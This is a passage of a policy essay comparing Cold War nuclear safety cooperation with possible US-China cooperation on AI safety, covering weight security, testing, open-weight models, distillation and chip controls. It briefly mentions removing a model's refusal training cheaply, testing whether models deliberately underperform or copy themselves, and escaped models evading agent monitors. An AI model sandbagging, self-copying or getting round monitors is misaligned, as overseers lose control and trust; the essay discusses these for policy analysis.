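Washington wanted Moscow to have such locks because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war as easily as an American one. If the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59 had carried a lock, the captain would have needed a code from Moscow to fire it, and he could not reach Moscow. The locks also would not have made Soviet warheads more powerful or missiles more accurate.

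In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, discussed the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is unclear how much the American hints influenced that decision, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

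### Ding's four cases

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when this kind of help succeeds. It uses archival documents and interviews to trace four cases in which the United States could have given another country safety or security technology for its nuclear weapons.

| Country | Years | What the United States could share | Outcome |
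|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | The basic idea of the lock | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Modern locks and related safety technology | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Modern locks and related safety technology | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex systems for securing weapons and materials | Shared |

Ding's explanation is that a simple idea can be passed on in a conversation, while a complex device takes years of contact between engineers. McNaughton needed only to explain that a weapon could have a coded switch, and Soviet engineers could design one. By the 1990s the locks were part of the warhead's design, and helping another country build them meant passing on know-how that engineers learn through practice and can't fully write down. The helpers also had to know the other side's weapons well enough to give useful advice without revealing their own secrets. American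 laboratories built this kind of relationship with Russian laboratories after the Soviet Union dissolved, but had no comparable relationship with China or Pakistan.

Two later works draw different lessons from the Soviet case. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier contact between the two countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) emphasises that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The second reading fits Ding's argument better. American and Soviet weapons engineers hardly knew each other in 1962, so the case is poor evidence that long acquaintance is necessary, although more complicated technology may require it.

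### Proliferation risk and political cost

Ding also considers two rival explanations. The first is that Washington withholds help when it might spread the ability to make nuclear weapons. This explains the Pakistani case well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so American officials worried that sharing the locks would break the treaty, though they gave Pakistan other help after 2001, including detectors and training for guards. The explanation fits China less well, because the treaty does recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. Proliferation risk probably still played some part, since Chinese organisations had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme and Washington feared that China might pass on what it learned.

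The second explanation is that helping a rival's nuclear forces gives a president's domestic opponents an easy line of attack. If so, the Soviet Union should have been the last country to get help, especially just after the Cuban crisis. But a president risks much less politically with a few sentences in a speech than with a programme of visits and joint projects, which opponents can attack for years. Complexity therefore raises the political risk as well as the technical difficulty, and the two are hard to separate using Ding's four cases.

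Recipients can also refuse the technology. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The Soviet Union did not face this risk because it received only the idea and built the locks itself.

The four cases show that neither proliferation risk nor political cost fully explains the outcomes, but they are too few to show that contact between engineers was the decisive factor. The United States was the potential helper in every case, and good political relations could have led to both the contact and the help. Russia opened its laboratories to Americans because the Cold War was over and it badly needed money. The most informative case would be one in which the engineers knew each other well and the governments still refused to share, and the history of American and Chinese nuclear laboratories comes fairly close to that.

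### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

Siegfried Hecker tells much of this history from memory in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchanges, so he has reason to think well of them, but he had access that few other Americans have had.

A Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978 to learn about nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One member, Yang Fujia of Fudan University, had ties to China's weapons programme that few people even in China knew about. In the early 1980s he arranged for Agnew, by then a private citizen, to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. He also brought Washington a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The Department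 of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

The legal argument was weak. The treaty bans giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but it bans help with making them only for countries without nuclear-weapon status. China had that status because it had tested a bomb early enough. China also asked for this help about a decade before the period Ding studied, so the scandals of the 1990s are less likely to explain the refusal.

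The two countries had more success with controlling nuclear materials. From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese specialists how to measure and track uranium and plutonium so that any theft would be noticed. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to build the foundation of China's safeguards system.

Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, in October 1994. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese weapons depended on careful handling for their safety. The weapons apparently lacked both a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the surrounding explosive goes off at a single point and an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. His hosts were interested in working on weapons safety and told him they wanted a few more nuclear tests to improve it. That week, without telling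 him, they carried out a test that served mainly to develop more advanced warheads, according to later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard. A July 1996 test in the same series demonstrated the safer explosive, so the series improved both the safety and the capability of Chinese weapons.

Washington approved a programme of exchanges between the laboratories in 1994, but the State Department limited it to non-proliferation and the control of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it, mostly out of concern about Chinese spying and China's links to Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began in 1997. The largest, in June 1998, was a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear material. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of the restrictions.

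### The Cox Report and what came after

A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox ended the programme. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of an advanced American warhead. In a report completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads. It also accused China of using the exchanges to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). The Chinese government then cut off contact with the American laboratories.

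A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said that contacts between laboratories could be valuable for safety, and wanted them assessed separately from the espionage. Hecker says nobody has proved that the leak came from Los Alamos. But China did steal secrets in the years when the exchanges were growing, so it was not unreasonable for Congress to ask whether the two were connected.

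Americans also used the exchanges to learn about their rival. Three of the five visitors to Lop Nur in 1990 worked in intelligence, and the visits gave Washington a view of China's weapons programme that it has not had since. Learning about the other side helps each government justify an exchange at home, but it also makes the exchange easier to portray as spying.

When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. This mattered to him personally because many people in China believed the Cox Report and had come to think that their country's famous weapons scientists had only copied others' work. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and no president since has been willing to sign such a letter.

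Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, and it opened in 2016. Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites eventually benefited from what the civilian institutes learned, though Americans no longer had the access to check.

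Experts from Stanford University and China cooperated on preventing nuclear terrorism without sharing devices. Brandt and Hecker explain that China could already build whatever equipment it thought essential, so the more useful question was what the equipment needed to do. In workshops that ran from 2014 until the pandemic stopped them in 2020, the experts studied how terrorists might get or use radioactive material, what a security system would have to detect, and how officials should respond. The Chinese experts had at first regarded nuclear terrorism as other countries' problem.

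Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down again, but private experts still meet. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and two Chinese organisations held a two-day Track 2 dialogue, part of a series that began in 2018, at the training centre near Beijing.

This history supports Ding on the value of contact, since cooperation lasted in the fields where Chinese specialists had spent long periods in American laboratories. But Washington turned down the request for locks before engineers could find out whether they could share the technology safely, and officials later kept weapons safety off the programme. Concern about political damage and spying therefore seems to have mattered more in the Chinese case than a lack of contact between specialists.

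Withholding help did not stop China from learning. Its weapons scientists began working with their Russian counterparts in about 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on the science behind nuclear weapons rather than safety. Los Alamos thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with weapon locks.

### Sorting AI safety work by what it gives away

American and Chinese AI researchers already know each other better than American and Soviet nuclear weapons engineers did. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most of these researchers work at universities, and the newest safety methods belong to companies with commercial reasons to keep them secret.

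Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could backfire. It could speed up AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Of the four fields they compare, they consider verification research and shared protocols the most suitable for rivals. They see more risk in joint infrastructure and model evaluation but don't rule out either. RAND likewise prefers topics such as incident reporting and risk management to technical research.

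The table applies their reasoning to five kinds of safety work, from the easiest to share to the hardest.

| Safety work | How much it would improve a rival's AI | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Hardly at all | A company's mistakes and weak points |
| Risk management practice | A little | Little, if it stays general |
| Security of model weights | Hardly at all | How to break in, if it goes into detail |
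| Evaluation methods | A little for most tests, a lot for some | Knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks |
| Alignment techniques | Often a lot | How companies train their best models |

**Incident reporting.** Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report and who should be told, without discussing how any model works. The United States might learn more than it teaches, since by January 2025 China had three sets of rules on AI systems, and RAND points out that all three required some form of incident reporting. The most obvious gap in the new US-China incident channel is the lack of a common definition of an incident.

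**Risk management practice** covers written procedures, such as the steps a developer takes before release or the test result that should make it stop. Both countries already have published frameworks to compare. A protocol should reveal little because it mostly records what the participants already know. The main danger is that governments and companies will push for rules that suit themselves, as they sometimes do when negotiating technical standards.

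**Security of model weights.** Anyone who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the model. Protecting them is the closest AI equivalent of the permissive action link, because it keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands without making it more powerful. If criminals stole a Chinese company's strongest unreleased model, Americans could be among the victims. No company can safely describe its defences to a rival, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that each could meet in its own way, as countries already do for encryption. The parallel is imperfect because security is useless for a model whose maker publishes the weights, as many Chinese companies do, and because each country's spies may prefer the other's models to be easy to steal.

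**Evaluation methods.** To find out whether a model could help make a virus, testers have to draw out its best performance, which is also the aim of a developer who wants a more useful model. For example, testers found that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step", and companies have since built the instruction into some products. A test of hacking ability can also serve as training material for a hacking model, and a good set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps in making them are hard. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk, as does the software that runs the tests. British and Singaporean government organisations already publish some of this software.

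Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This made models less likely to help with crimes, but it also made them pleasant and useful enough to sell. As RAND points out, the same method can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips.

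Ding's distinction between ideas and devices cuts across these categories. "Before you release a model, test whether it can copy itself" is a safety idea that takes seconds to pass on, and the recipient can build the test without trusting American software. A system that monitors thousands of AI agents inside a company is more like a modern permissive action link. Describing it properly would require long contact between engineers from both countries, and would show a rival or an escaped model how to get around it.

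### Exchanging testing practices

The US government has said more than the Chinese government about sharing safety methods. Bessent has said the new dialogue will cover ways of assessing models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. China's published summary of the September summit doesn't mention testing. Neither government has announced which tests it would discuss or which organisations would take part.

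Some information about testing is among the safest to share with a rival, and some is among the most dangerous. Officials could explain when they expect companies to test, how they check that a model isn't deliberately doing badly, and what they do if a model fails. They could also run both countries' tests on an open-weight model, which would reveal no company's secrets. They should probably keep test questions about weapons and methods for drawing out hidden abilities to themselves. The Stanford workshops suggest that the two countries could also start by agreeing on what a test must detect, with each writing its own.

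RAND thinks contact is worthwhile now, even without an ambitious goal, because officials may later need to cooperate quickly and it would help if they already knew each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly recommends that Washington and Beijing talk regularly. The nuclear exchanges support this advice, but they never recovered from an accusation of spying, and an AI programme might end the same way. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and a congressional report has accused the Department of Energy of letting China exploit joint research. If a spy stole an important model during an AI exchange, Congress might well blame the exchange whether or not it was responsible. The programme would be easier to defend if there were a clear public record of what each side had shared and an agreement from the start on how to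 handle accusations of spying.

### Helping a competitor

One objection to sharing safety methods is that they also make better products. Supporters reply that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument has become stronger since 2025, as AI has come to do more of the work of AI research.

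The same few months also matter for safety. If a Chinese company is about to build a system it can't control, Americans would want it to have the best methods now rather than next year. The two-country model of racing gives a rough way to compare the two concerns. In that model, each country loses 100 in a catastrophe and 20 if it is left behind. If a shared method cuts the chance of catastrophe from a Chinese project from 10% to 8%, the United States gains 2 on average. It should therefore share the method unless doing so raises its chance of being left behind by more than 10 percentage points. A general method for training more capable models might raise it that much, but a standard for securing weights almost certainly would not.

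This comparison assumes that the Chinese project goes ahead either way. The second objection is that people use a technology more because it is safer, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that let people drive faster. American officials withheld the locks from Pakistan partly because they feared it would feel able to keep its weapons closer to ready for launch.

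After Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, the number of warheads there kept growing, to about 7,300 in 1971. The locks made it easier to reassure Congress about having so many weapons at allied bases, although fear of the Soviet army would probably have brought most of them to Europe anyway.

Wider use can cancel out a safety improvement. If a new method halves the yearly chance that an AI system controlling part of a power grid fails badly, from 2% to 1%, then 100 such systems would average one bad failure a year instead of two. But if companies respond to the improvement by installing 300 systems, the average rises to three. A method that halves each system's risk no longer reduces the average number of failures once use has doubled.

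The objection is weakest where the rival is already using the technology. A lock is most useful on a weapon that has already been deployed, like the torpedo on B-59. Similarly, better safeguards for models that Chinese companies have already released to millions of people would mostly be beneficial. Incident reporting is also fairly safe, because a company that has to disclose failures has more reason to be careful about what it releases.

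The objection is much stronger when unreliability is the main reason a rival holds back from using a technology. Chinese commanders may be keeping AI out of some military decisions because they don't trust it. If American help made the software reliable enough that they trusted it, but not reliable enough for a crisis, the United States would have made an accidental war more likely.

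## Keeping dangerous AI from third parties

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to keep nuclear weapons from other countries than to limit their own. In 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. He thought many others might follow as the weapons became cheaper. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls the superpowers' response a "tacit partnership". By 1973 only two of the eight, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons. India tested a device the next year.

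### The bargain of 1968

Serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in Geneva in 1965, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was supplying its air defences. The hardest dispute was about West Germany. Washington had proposed a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries, and Moscow refused any treaty that allowed West Germans a share of control over the missiles. The Johnson administration dropped the fleet. In return, Moscow accepted wording that did not ban American nuclear bombs in Europe as long as Americans controlled them. The two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks later. The US Senate delayed its vote but approved the treaty the following March.

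The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members unequal duties. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. The other members promise not to acquire them, and to let the IAEA check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The superpowers' combined arsenal kept growing for 18 years after the treaty was signed. India never signed, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest.

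In practice, controls on suppliers did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without the bomb unless inspectors can track the material. India still managed to test a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on stricter terms of sale, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union also usually made buyers of its reactors return the used fuel, from which they could have extracted plutonium.

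The superpowers sometimes cooperated on individual cases. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, which confirmed the finding and joined other Western governments in pressing South Africa not to test. South Africa called off the test but went on to build six bombs in secret.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own. In the 1970s, the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on it to stop their weapons programmes.

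### Why the superpowers could agree

Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, trace the treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw international control as a way to preserve American dominance. By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could hope to regain a monopoly. But a third country with the bomb might drag both into a war that neither would survive.

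The timing fits their argument but has other possible explanations. The United Nations General Assembly had unanimously called for such a treaty in December 1961, when the United States was still far ahead. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, gave both superpowers a new reason to hurry. Mutual vulnerability probably mattered most because it changed the Soviet Union's place in the bargain. The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb, while the 1968 treaty made it one of the five countries allowed to have nuclear weapons.

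The AI protocol that Bessent announced in May 2026 has a similar aim, to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China has confirmed the talks but not this purpose. Before the summit, though, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue*.

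In one way, the shared interest is stronger than it was in 1968. A new nuclear power would have endangered the superpowers mostly by drawing them into a war it started, but a terrorist group that used AI to make a contagious virus would threaten Americans and Chinese directly, whichever country had the better models. James Fearon warns in Kreps and colleagues that very advanced AI could give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction.

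Acting on that interest would require more sacrifice from the two governments than the treaty required from the superpowers, because other countries made the main sacrifices under the treaty. A terrorist group would most likely get its AI from an American or Chinese company, so both governments would have to restrain their own industries.

### Four steps and what each country does

Keeping powerful models from non-state groups would take at least four steps. The table shows roughly where each country stands.

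| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agree which abilities are dangerous | Government testers concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons | An official safety framework lists misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge |
| Test before release | Companies have made voluntary commitments | The law requires a review of public chatbots, mostly for forbidden content |
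| Secure model weights | Leading companies protect their closed models | Companies protect closed models but publish many others |
| Restrict publication | The government encourages open-weight models | The government encourages open-weight models |

**Dangerous abilities.** Agreement should be easiest on biological weapons, which neither government wants anyone to make with a chatbot's help. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder because both governments are interested parties. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reports that both are testing frontier models as hacking tools. The US National Security Agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model in May, and Anthropic has accused Beijing of using its Claude model to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Asked about Chinese cyberattacks after the May summit, Trump said "what they do,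 we do too", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. A government can, without contradiction, use a weapon and deny it to criminals, as the nuclear powers do, but hackers who work for a government may later work for themselves.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a "release gate" for AI models could develop. Companies would first share their own test results with the government. Independent testers would then run their own tests, and eventually a regulator could hold back a model until its maker added safeguards.

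Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security review to offer chatbots to the public, but the review looks mainly for politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise illegal answers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does test for extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's. That is encouraging, because two governments can agree on a threshold only if their tests measure roughly the same thing.

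The White House spent more than a year denouncing rules on releasing models. By May 2026 it was considering a mandatory government review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The accord that leading American companies signed in September commits them to audits but sets no penalties.

Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for model weights. At level 3 a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level 5 it could hold off the most capable governments. No company had reached level 3 in 2024. Level 3 would provide most of the security needed for the aim Bessent described, so the two governments could ask their companies to keep out criminals without either government having to stop spying on the other.

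**Publication.** Restricting the publication of dangerous models matters most, because the other three steps achieve little if a company puts such a model on the internet. It also has the least support. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and Chinese policy does too. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour the dialogue, would keep open-weight policy out of it to avoid an argument.

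### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and much of the world uses them. Prominent American developers have also built products on them, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

Makers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. If a tester discovers a year after release that a model can help make a virus, its maker can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have. Users can copy a model indefinitely, as Horowitz and Kahn stress, whereas a country that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has one kilogram less.

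Restrictions in just one country therefore only delay third parties' access to dangerous AI. Suppose an American company builds a model that could help terrorists and keeps its weights safe. If Chinese companies are eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, and publish an equally capable model as soon as they have one, the American precautions protect the world for eight months. If the Chinese companies wait another six months before publishing, the protection lasts 14 months. Software makers can use that time to fix the flaws a model finds, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can improve their checks on customers.

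Chinese companies have good reasons to publish their models openly. Open models attract foreign users who might not trust a service run from China, and they let a company short of chips rely on its users' computing power. They also let poorer countries use AI without depending on an American company. This access corresponds to the peaceful technology that other countries received under the 1968 bargain in return for giving up the bomb. If Washington and Beijing restricted that access and offered nothing instead, those countries would have much the same complaint as India. Hatz describes a proposal called "NPT+", which would address this complaint by combining limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of its benefits.

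Companies may be able to release open-weight models that lack some dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and resisted a good deal of later training meant to teach it the missing knowledge, although it could still use dangerous information that a user gave it. Requiring such filtering for open-weight models would put little burden on Chinese companies and would directly serve the aim Bessent named. Filtering would work less well for hacking, because attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing it.

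### China as the country to be denied

American policy treats China both as a partner in keeping AI from terrorists and as the main target of its AI chip controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on the grounds that the chips are important for military advantage.

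Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he signalled that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. By the May summit, reportedly no H200s had reached China, because Chinese authorities were restricting purchases. According to CSIS, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at that summit.

Washington tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil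 also need licences to import the chips, because Washington thinks these countries are especially likely to let them reach China. The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China.

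Beijing regards the controls as containment. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Washington was stretching the idea of national security, and called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that went against the two countries' common understandings. Three weeks earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). From Beijing's point of view, the United States wants China's help in guarding a technology while trying to deny China the best of it, a complaint Moscow also made about the Baruch Plan.

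Many Americans think the controls make the world safer. McGuire wants a longer lead because it would give Washington leverage. If tighter controls extended the lead to the 18 to 24 months he thinks possible, the world would also have that long, instead of eight months, before a dangerous ability of an American model appeared in a Chinese open-weight model. Singer is much more hopeful than McGuire about talks, but he too rejects any deal that would trade chips for Chinese promises on safety. Bessent has gone further and called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

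Some American opponents of the controls doubt that the controls will preserve the lead. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that they deprive American companies of a huge market and push China to make its own chips sooner. The controls also don't stop people from using a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. They may even make the problem worse if a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models.

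The Cold War shows that a country can deny technology to a rival and still work with that rival to keep nuclear weapons from third parties. From 1950 the United States and its allies kept a joint list of advanced goods, including computers, that their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. The list was in force throughout the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not prevent them. But the United States was withholding goods such as computers, while the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union already had. With AI, the United States wants to limit China's access to the same technology that it wants to guard jointly with China.

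Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would encourage cooperation by letting any country import advanced chips once international inspectors had certified its rules for frontier AI. He thinks the suppliers are well placed to enforce this. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The agreement would resemble the 1968 bargain much more closely than the present controls do, because China could qualify by changing what it does. For the same reason, Washington is unlikely to accept the agreement while it regards a stronger China as the danger.

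### The distillation dispute

Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, other developers can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. A developer puts thousands of questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student learns to answer in a similar way without the developer seeing the teacher's weights.

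*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, shows how Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated them with another OpenAI model, compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of computing power because the answer to one expensive question can be reused.

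Companies can do the same on a much larger scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying in April, and in July Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). That month American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no concrete commitment. US agencies publicly repeated the accusation in September, the same month the two governments agreed on an AI incident channel.

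Both governments are partly right. Distillation is common everywhere and is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and developers who open thousands of false accounts presumably know they are breaking the rules. Hsiao's observation that Americans also build on Chinese models is a weaker defence than it looks, because the makers of those models chose to publish them.

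It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both accounts suit the interests of the people giving them. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a company that uses it still needs computing power of its own, so it better explains how a company stays close behind the leader than how it might overtake it.

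The greater worry for non-proliferation is that a student model may not pick up the safeguards of the model it learns from. A student trained on an American model's best programming answers may become good at finding software flaws without learning when to refuse. If its makers publish the weights, criminals get an ability the American company had tried to control. Biological knowledge is less likely to spread this way, because the American model should refuse the most dangerous questions, leaving the student no answers to learn from.

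American companies defend themselves against distillation by checking who their customers are and looking for suspicious patterns of questions. The same checks can catch a criminal group using a closed model to plan an attack, and any Chinese company with a closed model needs them too. The two governments could therefore exchange warnings about criminal users without settling whether distillation is theft. They would have to keep those warnings separate from the distillation dispute, because a Chinese company won't report suspicious accounts to Washington if it expects the information to be used as evidence for sanctions.

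## Verified limits on AI development

A limit on weapons requires each rival to give up something useful and to believe that the other has done the same. The United States first proposed such a limit for nuclear weapons ten months after Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the American plan to a United Nations commission. The plan called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in nuclear work, from uranium mines to the reactors that make plutonium, and license the harmless uses. Its inspectors could go anywhere. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of the ones it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

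Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out the controls. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check that the Soviets had stopped their own project. Moscow also refused to give up its veto when Washington could count on most of the votes. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

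Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the plan for lessons about AI. According to Hatz's summary, they blame its failure on rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They also found that the shock of the bomb briefly led powerful people to consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in the other side's technological lead. Fairer terms might not have been enough in 1946, since Stalin badly wanted his own bomb.

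### Satellites and inspectors

Disputes about inspection blocked most limits for the next 25 years. In 1955 Khrushchev dismissed an American proposal to let each country fly over the other's territory as a plan for spying. Satellites avoided this problem because by the 1960s each country was using them to photograph the other without permission. In the SALT I agreement and the ABM Treaty of 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

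Cold War negotiators limited things satellites could see. A missile silo took months to dig and a submarine took years to build, so analysts could count both. They could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, which is one reason SALT I capped launchers and let the number of warheads grow. SALT II, in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried.

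In 1983 American satellites revealed a serious violation of the ABM Treaty, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989. Detecting the radar during construction gave the Americans years to respond, but it did not make the Soviet government comply quickly.

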